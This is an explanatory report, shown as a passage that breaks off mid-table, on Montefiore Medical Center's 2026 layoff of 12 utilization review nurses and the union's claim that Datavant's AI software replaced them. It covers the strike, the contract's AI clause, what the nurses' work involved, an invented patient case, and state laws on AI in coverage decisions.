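# The layoff of 12 nurses at Montefiore Medical Center and the dispute over whether AI replaced them

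## What happened at Montefiore

In July 2026 Montefiore Medical Center, a private hospital in the Bronx, New York City, eliminated the jobs of 12 registered nurses. The nurses did utilization review, which involved checking patients' care against insurers' coverage rules and sending the insurers the evidence. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says that AI-powered software from the company Datavant replaced them, in breach of a contract that Montefiore's nurses had won by striking that winter. The hospital calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and describes the software as a program that helps with paperwork.

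The layoffs affected only 12 nurses, in a city where about 15,000 had walked out in January. They probably drew attention less for their size than for the union's claim that this is one of the first cases of AI displacing licensed health professionals. NJTODAY.NET's *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) repeated that claim.

### The hospital, the union and the company

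Montefiore Medical Center belongs to Montefiore Health System, which runs hospitals in the Bronx and in Westchester County, north of New York City. The 12 nurses handled patients' cases at the Moses, Einstein and Weiler campuses in the Bronx. In its press release *THE BRONX NEEDS REAL NURSES, NOT AI!* (2026), NYSNA describes itself as the largest union of registered nurses in the state, with about 45,000 members.

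Datavant, a health-data company backed by private equity, was formed in a $7 billion merger and says its network includes more than 80,000 health care sites, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026). The outlet is openly partisan and criticizes the union almost as harshly as the hospital. Prism (2026), a news outlet that interviewed one of the Montefiore nurses, reported that they used Datavant's tool to spend less time sending patients' information to insurers.

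A union contract is a binding agreement between an employer and a union on pay, staffing and working conditions. It covers a bargaining unit, the group of employees the union represents. If the union believes the employer has broken the contract, it files a grievance, a formal complaint. If the two sides cannot settle the grievance, it can go to arbitration, where a neutral outsider makes a binding decision. These decisions can take a long time and cost a hospital money. According to the union, an arbitrator in February 2026 awarded nearly $400,000 to some nurses at another New York hospital who had worked short-staffed in 2023 and 2024 (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026, *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*).

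### The strike, and how long it lasted

NYSNA and the hospitals began bargaining over new contracts in September 2025. On 12 January 2026, during a severe flu season, roughly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three private hospital systems (Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian). The city's mayor joined the picket line on the first day (Bloomberg Law, *Mamdani Joins NYC Nurses on Hospital Walkout Picket Line*, 2026).

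The union told Fox News that the nurses' main demands concerned staffing ratios, pay, benefits and protection from violence at work. On the picket lines at Montefiore, nurses also complained of excessive executive salaries, an understaffed emergency room and investment in wealthier suburbs at the expense of the Bronx. The hospitals called the union's demands unreasonable and exorbitant, and hired large numbers of temporary nurses.

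Montefiore and several Mount Sinai hospitals reached tentative agreements with the union, NYSNA, late on Sunday 8 February and early the next morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Nurses Land Tentative Deal to End Weeks-Long Strike* (2026). Nurses voted from 9 to 11 February. At Montefiore, 86% of those voting accepted the contract, according to the union's announcement, *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026). The last nurses were to return to work by Saturday 14 February.

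The three-year settlement raises pay by about 4% a year, or more than 12% in all, keeps the nurses' health benefits at no extra cost to them, and increases staffing. It adds measures against violence, such as wearable panic alarms and more weapons detectors at entrances. At Montefiore it also sets guidelines for dealing with immigration agents. For the first time, it includes a clause on artificial intelligence, which is central to the later dispute.

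Nobody at Montefiore seems to have considered that clause the most important gain in February. The union gave it one line in its list of eight gains. Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse and union leader at the hospital, spoke that day of the "wins in safe staffing standards" and did not mention AI. Five months later, Kalathil was the union's main voice accusing Montefiore of breaking the contract by replacing nurses with AI.

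The strike at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ended on 11 February, according to AP's *NewYork-Presbyterian nurses back on the job after 41-day strike* (2026). Most reports on the layoffs wrongly state that the 12 Montefiore nurses had come back from a 41-day strike. That figure is the length of the NewYork-Presbyterian strike, which ran from 12 January through 21 February, when nurses there ratified a deal after voting down an earlier one. Hutchinson (2026), in *Largest nurses strike in New York City history ends*, also correctly used 41 days for the citywide action, counting up to that final vote. Later writers applied the citywide total to Montefiore.

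Counted the same way, Montefiore's nurses were on strike for 31 days up to their vote. Our Town's *NY-Presbyterian Nurses Ratify Contract Ending Bitter Strike* (2026) dates the return to work to 14 February, and those who went back that day had been away for 33 days. TechSpot, a technology news site, starts the strike on 10 January, two days early. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, mistakenly dates Montefiore's ratification to 14 February, the day of the return rather than the vote.

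### From the return to work to the layoff letters

The account of what the 12 nurses found when they returned from the strike comes almost entirely from one of them, Marilyn Shuler. She told Prism that they had to start using Datavant's tool after the strike. They assumed it was there to clear the cases that had piled up while they were out, but once the number of cases was back to normal, they learned they had to keep using it.

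The story is plausible, since a month without the regular reviewers would leave a backlog, and a hospital might well bring in an outside tool to deal with it. But it is still unclear when Montefiore signed with Datavant, and whether the hospital had already arranged for the tool while its negotiators were agreeing to safeguards on AI.

The main local report, the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), calls the technology "forthcoming", which suggests it had not yet arrived in early July. If Shuler is right, the nurses had already been working with it for several months by then. The word may only reflect how little the hospital had told anyone. In the same report, Shuler describes a workflow that changed without explanation soon after the strike.

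Shuler's colleagues went to their union representatives, and the union contacted management. Accounts differ on how much time then passed before the layoffs. The Bronx Times reports that about a month went by without a response before the whole unit heard of them, while TechSpot reports about three months between the union's approach and the notices. The nurses had returned in mid-February, three and a half months before the date on the notices, 28 May. Both intervals could be roughly right if the nurses put up with the tool while they thought it was temporary and complained only when it stayed, but that is a guess.

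On 6 May, National Nurses Day, a union representative told the nurses that the hospital planned to eliminate all 12 positions, according to Shuler, as reported by Prism. This seems to conflict with the statement in *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* that the union heard nothing from management until the termination notices arrived, because someone had told the representative about the plan three weeks earlier. If that person was a Montefiore manager, management told the union sooner than the union has suggested. That would not mean the hospital had discussed the plan with the union, and the union's first grievance is about the hospital's failure to do so.

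The Bronx Times printed a passage from the letters that the hospital's human resources department sent to each nurse, dated 28 May. The department wrote that "your position will be eliminated 45 days from the date of this letter", which is 12 July. It expressed regret and promised to work with the nurse to find out whether there were suitable positions elsewhere, within the terms of the union contract. The World Socialist Web Site noted that the letter did not guarantee one. The printed passage gives no reason for the decision and mentions neither Datavant nor AI. The letters therefore prove the layoffs, their number and their date, but the union's claim about the cause needs other evidence.

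In *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, a report for the labor-movement magazine Labor Notes, Hughes (2026) writes that the nurses learned in early July that a contract with Datavant had replaced their jobs. Given the letters, they must have first heard before then that their jobs would be cut. Hughes also gives the nurses' formal title, Care Transitions Clinical Coordinator, which other coverage leaves out.

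### The town hall and the hospital's reply

NYSNA took the dispute public on 1 July with a virtual town hall, eleven days before the jobs were to end. Shuler, speaking for the 12, asked Montefiore to call off the job cuts and to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". She also wanted AI to assist the nurses instead of taking their place, and a meeting between management and the department's nurses. These requests are more moderate than the slogan heading the union's press release, since a hospital could grant all four and keep Datavant's software. Shuler later made a similar point to The Guardian, in remarks that TechSpot reprinted, saying "We're not against technology"; the objection was to new technology without evidence behind it.

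Shuler worked at Montefiore for 39 years, but the Bronx Times and Prism both report that only six of those were in utilization review. The other 33 were in other departments. Several reports put the 39 years directly beside the words "utilization review nurse", which could lead readers to think Shuler had spent nearly four decades dealing with insurers. The shorter time in utilization review doesn't much weaken the union's case, since the union argues that reviewers bring experience from elsewhere in nursing to the job.

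Another nurse, Ajita Mathew, who had worked at Montefiore for 20 years, said management had told the nurses that someone would click on the needed "clinicals", the parts of a patient's chart that serve as evidence, and that these would then go to the insurer. She said it was unclear whether a nurse or a machine would do the clicking. Nurses at the meeting also worried about what Datavant might do with patients' records, citing a past data breach and the company's links to Palantir, a data-analysis firm that works for the US immigration authorities.

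Several Bronx politicians took the nurses' side:

- Shirley Aldebol, who chairs the City Council's labor committee, called on Montefiore to halt the layoffs, stop the 45-day clock and hold a "meaningful discussion" with the nurses about any plan to bring in AI.
- Assembly Member Jeffrey Dinowitz feared a precedent. If the hospital got away with replacing these 12, Dinowitz said, it would do the same "in every possible area".
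- Assembly Member Amanda Septimo also asked for the layoffs to stop, and wanted technology to support health workers.
- Assembly Member George Alvarez sent a statement against hospitals that choose "profits over patients".
- State Senator Nathalia Fernandez was more guarded, and asked for transparency and real engagement with workers in any decision that could affect jobs or care.

Assembly Member Karines Reyes also attended, and other officials sent staff. All of them were responding to what the nurses had told them. Their statements put political pressure on the hospital but add no evidence about whether the software is AI or whether it took over the nurses' work.

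Montefiore answered through Joe Solmonese, its senior vice president for government relations and strategic communications. The reply is two sentences long, and Norwood News' *NYSNA Allege Montefiore Plans to Replace Some Nurses with AI Systems* carried it in full. The first sentence reads: "As is often the case, the claims by NYSNA are inaccurate and misleading." In the second, Solmonese said that what is true is that Montefiore is "always investing in new technology" to ensure the best care and outcomes for its patients, and that it will continue to do so for the good of the people it serves. (Norwood News is a community paper that an affiliate of Montefiore founded in 1988. It reported the union's claims at length, as allegations.)

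A spokesperson told the Bronx Times that the technology was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process" and that it had no connection to Palantir.

Solmonese's denial did not specify which of the union's claims were inaccurate. The union had made at least five: that 12 nurses were losing their jobs, that Datavant's software would do their work, that the software is AI, that all this broke the contract, and that patients could suffer. The hospital's own letters establish the first. Prism took the reply as a denial that Datavant had replaced the workers, which is a fair reading, though Solmonese did not say so outright. The spokesperson did not tell Prism whether the program uses AI. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the hospital also declined to say who would now do the nurses' work or to answer questions about its relationship with Datavant.

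Employers often say little in public about an ongoing grievance, and a lawyer might well have advised Montefiore to do the same, so its reticence is weak evidence that the union is right. Because the hospital has said little, most of the detail in the public account comes from the nurses, and there is no detailed account from the hospital to compare with theirs.

### After the jobs ended

The jobs ended on Sunday 12 July. Shuler says the 12 nurses were the entire department. The contract lets nurses who lose their positions use their seniority to claim other jobs in the hospital, and some of the 12 chose to retire, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), an article that draws mainly on Labor Notes and other outlets. It is unclear how many of the 12 still work at Montefiore.

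By then, the union's version was starting to be repeated as fact. On 13 July, an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, listed the case. The entry, OECD's *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026), states that the hospital replaced the nurses with AI-powered software and that the event "clearly involves an AI system". The entry is not independent evidence for the claim, because its summary is labeled AI-generated and a notice warns against treating the monitor's contents as the OECD's official view.

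News of the union's first grievance broke the same month. In it, the union says Montefiore gave notice of the layoffs without the two sides first meeting to discuss ways to avoid them.

Campaigners then used the layoffs as the occasion for a wider protest, a national day of action on Friday 4 September. The first rally was planned for noon outside a Kaiser hospital in San Francisco, with others at hospitals and clinics around the country. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* reported that several New Jersey groups planned to join an action at Montefiore. The five initial endorsers included a committee for a labor party and two campaigns for single-payer health care, a system in which one public insurer pays for everybody's treatment, but not NYSNA. The organizers demanded an end to unchecked AI in patient care, a national single-payer system, and an end to the firing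 of health workers with Temporary Protected Status, many of them Haitian. The article is an announcement from two days before the event, so it gives the organizers' plans but not the turnout.

By December the argument had moved to the meaning of the contract. Kalathil told Hughes that Montefiore says it is not employing AI, but that it has given the work to a company that uses AI heavily. Hospital executives now said they did not know exactly which technology Datavant uses for the job, so the AI clause might not apply. In the summer, management had instead told Mathew that Datavant's system is not AI.

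The Rupture Brief reported on 8 December that the nurses had filed a second grievance. They suspect that managers are doing some of the work that Datavant was supposed to take over, even though the contract reserves that work for members of the bargaining unit. If they are right, software took over only part of the 12 nurses' work, and people outside the union do the rest. Neither grievance had led to a ruling by that date.

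## What utilization review nurses do, and whether it is clinical work

Montefiore's defense of the layoffs relies heavily on its spokesperson's claim that the new software is "nonclinical" and helps with paperwork. If the 12 nurses' work was also nonclinical, the hospital automated an office job. The union has a much stronger complaint if the work was clinical, because the hospital then removed licensed nurses from a task that calls for them.

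The spokesperson described the program, not the nurses' jobs, as nonclinical. A nonclinical program can take over part of a clinical job and leave the rest to somebody else, or to nobody. Little can therefore be concluded from the label without knowing what the nurses' jobs involved.

### The hospital's reviewer and the insurer's

Hospitals and insurers both employ nurses to do utilization review. The reviewers on each side read much the same records, often against the same written criteria. An insurer's reviewers can approve coverage and its doctors can refuse it, while a hospital's reviewers can only argue for coverage.

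The 12 nurses did utilization review for the hospital, not for insurers. According to the World Socialist Web Site, such nurses assemble the clinical justification for care, spot missing information, answer insurers' questions, and appeal denials of treatments, surgeries and longer stays.

Most of the public worry about AI in this field concerns insurers. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states, in which 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that included utilization management and prior authorization. KFF adds that hospitals also use AI to prepare claims and get them paid. The Montefiore dispute is about a hospital's use of AI, so the fear that an algorithm will refuse care does not apply directly. Software working for a hospital cannot deny a patient coverage,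 but it could present a poor case to the insurer for covering the patient's care.

The insurer decides whether to cover care, while the hospital's reviewer decides what to send the insurer, what to ask the doctor, and how hard to press for coverage. Some of the nurses' statements blur this distinction. Shuler, for example, told the Bronx Times that patients can fall through the cracks "when AI becomes the only basis for these decisions".

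### A hospital stay, step by step

The sequence below is typical of American hospitals, and Montefiore's own may have differed in detail.

Utilization review begins with the patient's status. When someone in the emergency room is too sick to go home, a doctor either admits the patient as an inpatient or keeps the patient under observation, which hospitals bill as outpatient care. The patient may not notice the difference, since the ward and the drugs can be the same. Observation usually lasts a day or two, while doctors work out whether the patient needs admission, and insurers usually pay much less for it. Medicare generally treats a stay as inpatient if the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care over at least two midnights. Since 2024, private Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow that rule too. Commercial insurers mostly choose their own criteria.

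Next, a reviewer at the hospital compares the chart with a set of criteria. The two best-known sets are InterQual, owned by UnitedHealth Group (the parent of the country's largest health insurer), and MCG, owned by the media company Hearst. Both are commercial libraries of checklists arranged by condition. A checklist for pneumonia would cover findings such as the patient's oxygen level and breathing rate, and treatments such as intravenous drugs. The reviewer enters what the chart shows to find out whether the case meets the criteria for inpatient care.

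A checklist only approximates the standard of medical necessity. Insurers typically define necessary care as care that fits accepted medical practice and the patient's illness, in a setting no more intensive than the patient needs. In many disputes over hospital stays, everybody agrees that the patient needed treatment but disagrees about whether it had to happen in an inpatient bed. Criteria sets make this loose standard quick to check, but they can miss a patient who has several problems at once, each just short of a threshold.

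New York largely lets whoever reviews for the insurer choose the criteria. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 4900 Definitions* (2024), each reviewing organization has a plan that sets out how it develops its written criteria and what clinical information it might consider.

If a case falls short, the hospital's nurse can search the chart for facts left out of the review, ask the treating doctor for clarification, or pass the case to a physician adviser. The adviser, a doctor the hospital employs to give a second opinion on a patient's status, may recommend observation or think the case is strong enough to argue anyway.

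The reviewer then picks out the pages of the patient's record that support the stay, known as "clinicals", and sends them through the insurer's web portal, by fax, or over a link between the hospital's and insurer's record systems. Ajita Mathew told the Bronx Times it was "heartbreaking" to see the department's work "reduced to a click".

The hospital's choice of which pages to send matters because New York defines a denial, or "adverse determination", as a finding that care is not medically necessary "upon review based on the information provided". The insurer's reviewer does not examine the patient, so if the hospital leaves out the page that shows the care was necessary, the insurer can refuse coverage in good faith.

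The exchange repeats during the hospital stay, in a process called concurrent review. The insurer approves a number of days, and the hospital sends new evidence to get more. Under New York's Public Health Law (January 2026 text on FindLaw), the insurer's reviewer has one business day to answer a request for continued care, three business days for most prior authorizations, and 30 days for care that has already ended. An approval of continued care must include the date of the next review.

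A complete first submission matters under that law for two reasons. The reviewer's time limit starts only once the reviewer has the necessary information, and a missed deadline generally counts as a denial, which the patient's side then has to appeal.

New York also allows only a "clinical peer reviewer" at the insurer to deny coverage for a hospital stay, though a trained nurse there can approve it. The reviewer will nearly always be a licensed doctor, but the definition also includes other professionals who share a profession, and the same or a similar specialty, with whoever usually treats the condition.

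When an insurer denies care or seems likely to, a doctor from the hospital can call the insurer's doctor for a discussion known as a peer-to-peer. New York gives doctors a right to a version of this. If the insurer denies care without trying to discuss it with the doctor who recommended it, that doctor can request a reconsideration. The doctor and a clinical peer reviewer must hold it within one business day, unless the care is already over. The hospital's nurse does not make the call but often prepares for it by summarizing the facts and the criterion in dispute.

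A denial can still be appealed. The written notice must give the reasons, explain how to appeal, and offer the criteria on request. A patient still in the hospital can use a faster appeal, in which the insurer must provide reasonable access to its clinical peer reviewer, according to the appeals section of the same law on FindLaw. After that, the patient can appeal to a state-certified outside reviewer. A doctor who decides an external appeal must have practiced in the relevant specialty for at least five years. By this stage the hospital is writing for an expert, and documents sent without an argument are unlikely to succeed.

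### An invented case

The patient, her insurer's criteria and the amounts of money in this example are invented. A 64-year-old woman with chronic heart failure arrives at the emergency room by ambulance at 11 p.m. with a fever and a cough. She has commercial insurance regulated by New York. An X-ray shows pneumonia. The doctor admits her as an inpatient and orders an antibiotic and a diuretic to clear excess fluid, both given intravenously.

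Suppose the insurer's criteria for an inpatient stay call for either of two things:

- an oxygen saturation below 90% while the patient breathes ordinary air; or
- acute heart failure that needs at least two doses of a diuretic by vein within 24 hours.

The patient's vital signs table gives her oxygen saturation as 91%, and her diagnosis list includes "heart failure, chronic". A reader who takes both entries at face value marks the case as not meeting the criteria, though her saturation misses the cutoff by less than two percentage points.

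A nurse who reads further might see in a nursing note that the patient was getting two liters of oxygen a minute through a tube under her nose when the emergency room took the 91% reading. The table leaves out the flow rate. Her saturation on ordinary air was probably lower, so the 91% can't be compared with a threshold for ordinary air. The nurse then looks for an earlier reading and finds one on the ambulance crew's sheet, which was scanned into the record as a picture. The crew measured 86% before giving the patient any oxygen, so she does meet the criteria.

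The doctor also described her heart failure only as "chronic", but it looks like it has acutely worsened. She weighs three kilograms more than she did at a clinic visit two weeks earlier, her legs are swollen, and by morning she has had two doses of the diuretic. The nurse cannot change the diagnosis but can ask the doctor whether the record is complete, and the doctor can add "acute" if they think it applies. The question has to be open because hospitals earn more when the chart describes a sicker patient, so a nurse who suggests the answer is helping to inflate the bill.

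Medicare pays most hospitals a fixed sum for an inpatient stay, calculated by multiplying a base rate by a weight for the type of case. Many other insurers do something similar. With a base rate of $9,000 and a weight of 1.2, the hospital would receive $10,800 for her inpatient stay, compared with an assumed $3,000 for observation.

| Insurer's final answer | Payment to the hospital |
| --- | --- |
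| Covers an inpatient stay | $10,800 |
| Covers observation only | $3,000 |
| Refuses to pay for the stay | $0 |

Suppose the hospital would win inpatient payment 40% of the time with the bare entries and 80% of the time with the fuller version, and would otherwise get the observation rate. The nurse's reading is then worth 0.4 times the $7,800 difference between the two payments, or $3,120 on average. It would be worth more if the alternative were a full denial.

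The same arithmetic shows why a hospital might let the nurses go anyway. Suppose a nurse's review costs $90 a case, software costs $10, and the easy cases turn out the same either way. The nurse then has to bring in an extra $80 per case on average to be worth keeping. At $3,120 for each close case, about one case in 39 has to be close. If close cases are rarer than that, the hospital saves money with the software even though it loses cases a nurse would have won, and the patients in those cases get none of the savings.

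A lot depends on how common such cases are, and neither side has published a count of the cases in which the nurses made the difference. Shuler told the Bronx Times that "the majority of our cases are complex and don't fit a template", but a complex case can still be approved whoever handles it. If a nurse's reading changed the outcome in anything like a majority of cases, the layoffs would badly hurt Montefiore itself, which suggests that management either doesn't believe this happens so often or expects somebody else to catch the difficult cases.

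### Which parts need a nurse's training

The steps involve four kinds of work, which need a nurse to very different degrees.

| Kind of work | Example from the invented case | Does it need a nurse's training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Finding the vital signs, the X-ray report and the drug orders | Rarely |
| Matching to criteria | Comparing 91% with the 90% threshold | Usually not, but sometimes badly |
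| Judgment | Seeing that the 91% is misleading and that "chronic" may be incomplete | Yes, or comparable training |
| Persuasion | Explaining to the insurer why she could not safely go home | Largely |

Retrieving information from a patient's record is paperwork. Either software or a clerk who knows the record system can find yesterday's blood results.

It is harder to say whether matching is clinical work. Most items on a checklist need only a careful reader, but the reader does not know in advance which ones need more. In the invented case, a conscientious clerk would have copied down 91% and moved on, not knowing, as any nurse would, that two liters of oxygen raise the reading.

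Choosing which clinical records to send the insurer also takes judgment, unless the choice is routine. To pick the page that decides a case, the reviewer has to understand what is wrong with the patient and which fact the insurer's doctor will doubt. Persuading the insurer takes the same knowledge, plus some experience of what insurers accept, which nurses learn on the job rather than in nursing school. A doctor has to handle any phone call with the insurer's doctor.

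This doesn't mean that only a nurse can do the work. A doctor could, and a good language model may well be able to account for the effect of supplemental oxygen on a saturation reading. Whether a task is clinical depends on the knowledge it requires. Two separate questions are whether software has that knowledge and which of these steps Datavant's system takes over.

### The argument that it is paperwork

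The best argument for Montefiore's position that the work was not clinical is that the nurses treated nobody. Doctors ordered the care, and other nurses gave it. A patient with pneumonia would have received the same antibiotic on the same night without a reviewer. The reviewer prepares a file for a payer so that a bill gets paid. Coding diagnoses for billing and defending malpractice suits also take medical knowledge, but few people would call those jobs clinical.

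New York law gives this view some support. The Public Health Law's rules on utilization review let "administrative personnel" at insurers do intake screening, data collection and "non-clinical review functions". The term "non-clinical" is nearly the one Montefiore used. If Datavant's program only gathers and sends records, the spokesperson described it fairly.

When a case depends on a subtle medical judgment, a doctor can step in, either the physician adviser or the doctor who makes the decision. On this view, the nurse's role is to pass information from the chart to the doctors.

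### The argument that it is clinical

The union's best argument is that a reviewer has to judge whether a patient with particular illnesses could safely have had less care, which is a medical question even when money depends on it. New York's definitions similarly limit utilization review to assessing whether a patient needed the care. They exclude checks on whether a hospital applied the right billing code, and any coverage issue other than medical necessity.

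The supervision rule also weakens the hospital's position. In New York, the administrative staff who collect data for insurers must work under a licensed health care professional. The legislature apparently wanted a clinician in charge of even the clerical part. At the town hall, Shuler asked to keep a licensed nurse on the final review, which would be a similar arrangement on the hospital's side.

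The doctors are also a weaker safeguard than they seem, because a physician adviser sees only the cases that someone refers, and the treating doctor calls only about the denials that someone brings up. In the invented case, the mistake would have happened at the first step. A reader who took the 91% at face value would have reported that the patient didn't need inpatient care, and the adviser might well have agreed.

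Montefiore called the job Care Transitions Clinical Coordinator, according to Hughes. The title alone doesn't show that the work was clinical, since a hospital can use the word to recruit nurses. But Montefiore hired registered nurses for the work, at nurses' wages, when it could have hired clerks, so someone there presumably thought nursing training was useful.

The comparison with the insurer's side is a weak point in the union's argument. The law requires a licensed professional to judge medical necessity for the insurer because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of care. A hospital's reviewer has no power to refuse, so the requirement does not show that arguing the hospital's side is professional work or how much skill it takes.

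On balance, the job was clinical, with a lot of paperwork. Its purpose was administrative, and the nurses probably spent much of an ordinary day retrieving and sending records. But the job also required reading charts with a nurse's judgment, which was the reason to hire nurses for it. Montefiore's word, "nonclinical", may fit the program, but it is a poor description of what the 12 nurses did. If the software only moves records, either someone still does the clinical part of the job or the hospital has stopped doing it.

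### Who must decide, according to the law

None of the main federal and state laws on utilization review requires a hospital to use a nurse for its part of the review, and most don't regulate the hospital's part at all.

The exception is Medicare's condition of participation on utilization review, 42 CFR 482.30, which hospitals must meet to take part in the program. In the January 2025 text on FindLaw, a hospital must have a plan for reviewing the medical necessity of admissions, lengths of stay and services for its Medicare and Medicaid patients. A committee with at least two doctors carries out the review. Its other members must come from the list in 482.12(c)(1), available on eCFR, the government's online edition, which covers doctors, dentists, podiatrists, optometrists, chiropractors and clinical psychologists. Registered nurses are not on the list, so the rule does not allow them to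 serve as committee members.

The committee also has a different job from the 12 nurses. It checks the hospital and can find that a stay was unnecessary. It must first consult the treating doctor, and if that doctor disagrees, at least two committee members must agree that the stay was unnecessary. The rule bars anyone with a direct financial interest in the hospital, or a professional role in the patient's care, from conducting the review. It lets hospitals review most cases by sampling, and hospitals on Medicare's standard payment system need to review a stay for its length only when it is exceptionally long. Montefiore could comply with the rule without employing any utilization review nurses.

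In practice, hospitals hand much of the daily work to case managers, many of them nurses. Cesta (2014), a nurse, writes in *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services*, a guide for case managers, that the Medicare conditions are "not optional" for their work. The Medicaid rule comes a little closer to requiring such staff. It calls for a committee of at least two physicians "assisted by other professional personnel" (reproduced in CustomsMobile, *Organization and composition of UR committee*). A nurse would fit that description, but so would other professionals.

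New York's rules on who may deny care apply to "utilization review agents", and a parallel section of the Insurance Law repeats them for insurers. The Public Health Law exempts a hospital's internal quality assurance program unless the program is tied to a way of financing care. A lawyer for the nurses could argue that Montefiore's department has such a tie and is therefore covered. The argument would be weak, because the law is about people who determine medical necessity, and the 12 nurses were asking someone else to determine it.

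#### The laws on AI

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known state law on AI in coverage decisions. It bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may determine. The law applies to health plans and insurers, including those that work through a contractor, but not to hospitals seeking payment.

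Seven other states passed such laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026): Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. KFF describes Illinois's law as letting only a "clinical peer" deny care as medically unnecessary. Utah requires whoever refuses prior authorization to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

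These laws all regulate the payer's side. Colorado's has one of the longer lists of regulated entities, which includes insurers, pharmacy benefit managers, private utilization review organizations and managed care entities, but not hospitals, as Becker's reported in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Georgia's law expressly permits AI for automating tasks and cutting administrative work, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). That permission applies to health insurance determinations, but it sets administrative work apart, a distinction Montefiore would welcome.

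Federal rules follow the same pattern. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in May that Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care. Medicare Advantage plans may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review their denials. In Medicaid managed care plans, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make any denial. KFF points out that federal law generally exempts employers' self-insured plans from the state laws, and that those plans cover most workers with insurance through an employer. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override many state AI laws, which could void some of the state protections.

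New York is not on RISE's list of states with such laws, new or old. Its legislators have introduced two pairs of bills. The older pair dates from May 2025, and its text in New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the public health law and the insurance law* (2025) closely follows California's statute. One clause would require utilization review agents and insurers to ensure that the software does not "supplant health care provider decision-making". Both versions were in committee as of 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07896* (2025) and *NY A08556* (2025).

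The newer pair of bills is tougher on insurers. New York State Assembly's *A. 11048* would require whoever denies care to sign a statement saying how long they spent on the case and whether they read the medical records or only a prepared summary. Insurers would also have to disclose their algorithms and the data used to train them. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S10241* (2026) dates the Senate version to 8 May. The bill would make it easier for hospitals to write appeals but would not affect who writes them.

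Neither pair of bills seems to have become law. In October, Gonzalez (2026), who sponsored the older Senate bill, urged the governor in *New York still needs more AI regulation* to sign AI bills that the legislature had passed. Those bills were about chatbots and data centers.

#### Attempts to protect clinicians at hospitals

A few proposed bills would regulate AI where nurses work. California's AB 2575 would have required hospitals and clinics that use clinical decision software for patient care to tell staff that they may override it, according to the legislature's summary (California State Assembly, *AB 2575*, 2026). But the right to override covered only workers "providing direct patient care", which would have excluded nurses who read charts for an insurer's benefit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026.

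On the same day, Newsom signed laws that protect the professional judgment of doctors and other licensed providers when they use AI in patient care (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). California's unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for that year (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). The two they lost were the ones meant to protect health care workers.

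SB 903, another bill that Newsom vetoed, drew a line in mental health care similar to the one in the Montefiore dispute. It would have let AI score a patient's questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the score, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac. In utilization review, matching a chart to a checklist is like scoring the questionnaire, and noticing that the 91% is misleading is like interpreting the score.

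The proposal closest to the 12 nurses' situation is Illinois General Assembly's *SB3702* (2026), which would prohibit substituting AI for the services of a registered nurse. Its last listed action was a referral to a Senate panel on AI and social media in February. The bill makes exceptions for "nonclinical activity", so a hospital in Montefiore's position could still defend itself by describing the nurses' work as nonclinical.

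## What Datavant's system does, and whether it is AI

Montefiore calls the program "nonclinical," which describes its purpose and doesn't rule out AI, since a program for paperwork can still run on it. NYSNA calls the system "AI-powered software" but gave no technical evidence that it uses AI. In their July statements, neither the union nor the hospital named the Datavant product involved.

Datavant sells AI, but the system the nurses describe at Montefiore sounds more like a service for sending records, in which a person picks the pages and software delivers them. The evidence for this is thin and doesn't rule out a more capable system.

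### A company that moves medical records

Today's Datavant was formed by a merger between the original Datavant and Ciox Health. The original Datavant linked sets of anonymized patient data for medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *How Datavant's $7B deal with Ciox Health impacts the health data market*. Its method, tokenization, replaces a patient's name and other identifying details with a code, so that researchers can match records of the same person without knowing who it is. Ciox Health transferred more than 50 million patient records a year. The investors, led by the investment firm New Mountain Capital, included the venture arm of the insurer Cigna. Datavant (2021) announced on 28 July 2021 that the merger had closed and that the combined company would keep the Datavant name.

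The Ciox side of the business matters more here. Patients, lawyers, other hospitals and insurers constantly ask hospitals for copies of records. Someone has to find the pages, check that the requester has a right to them, and send them. The trade calls this "release of information". Datavant (2024) reported processing more than 60 million record requests in 2023, of which over 15 million came from health plans. The company says on its product page, *Release of information*, that 70 of the country's top 100 health systems depend on it for this work.

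Release of information resembles one step in the 12 nurses' work, sending the clinicals to the insurer. But a clerk who releases records usually sends what the requester has specified, while a utilization reviewer chooses pages that support an argument. A hospital can buy an existing service to send its clinicals if it is willing to treat them as an ordinary records request, but somebody still has to choose the pages.

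### What Datavant sells to hospitals

The table compares the main products in Datavant's *Healthcare providers*, its product list for hospitals as of April 2026, with the nurses' work.

| Product | What it does | Who or what does the work | Overlap with the nurses' jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of information | Finds and sends records that someone has requested | Software and Datavant's staff | Sending clinicals |
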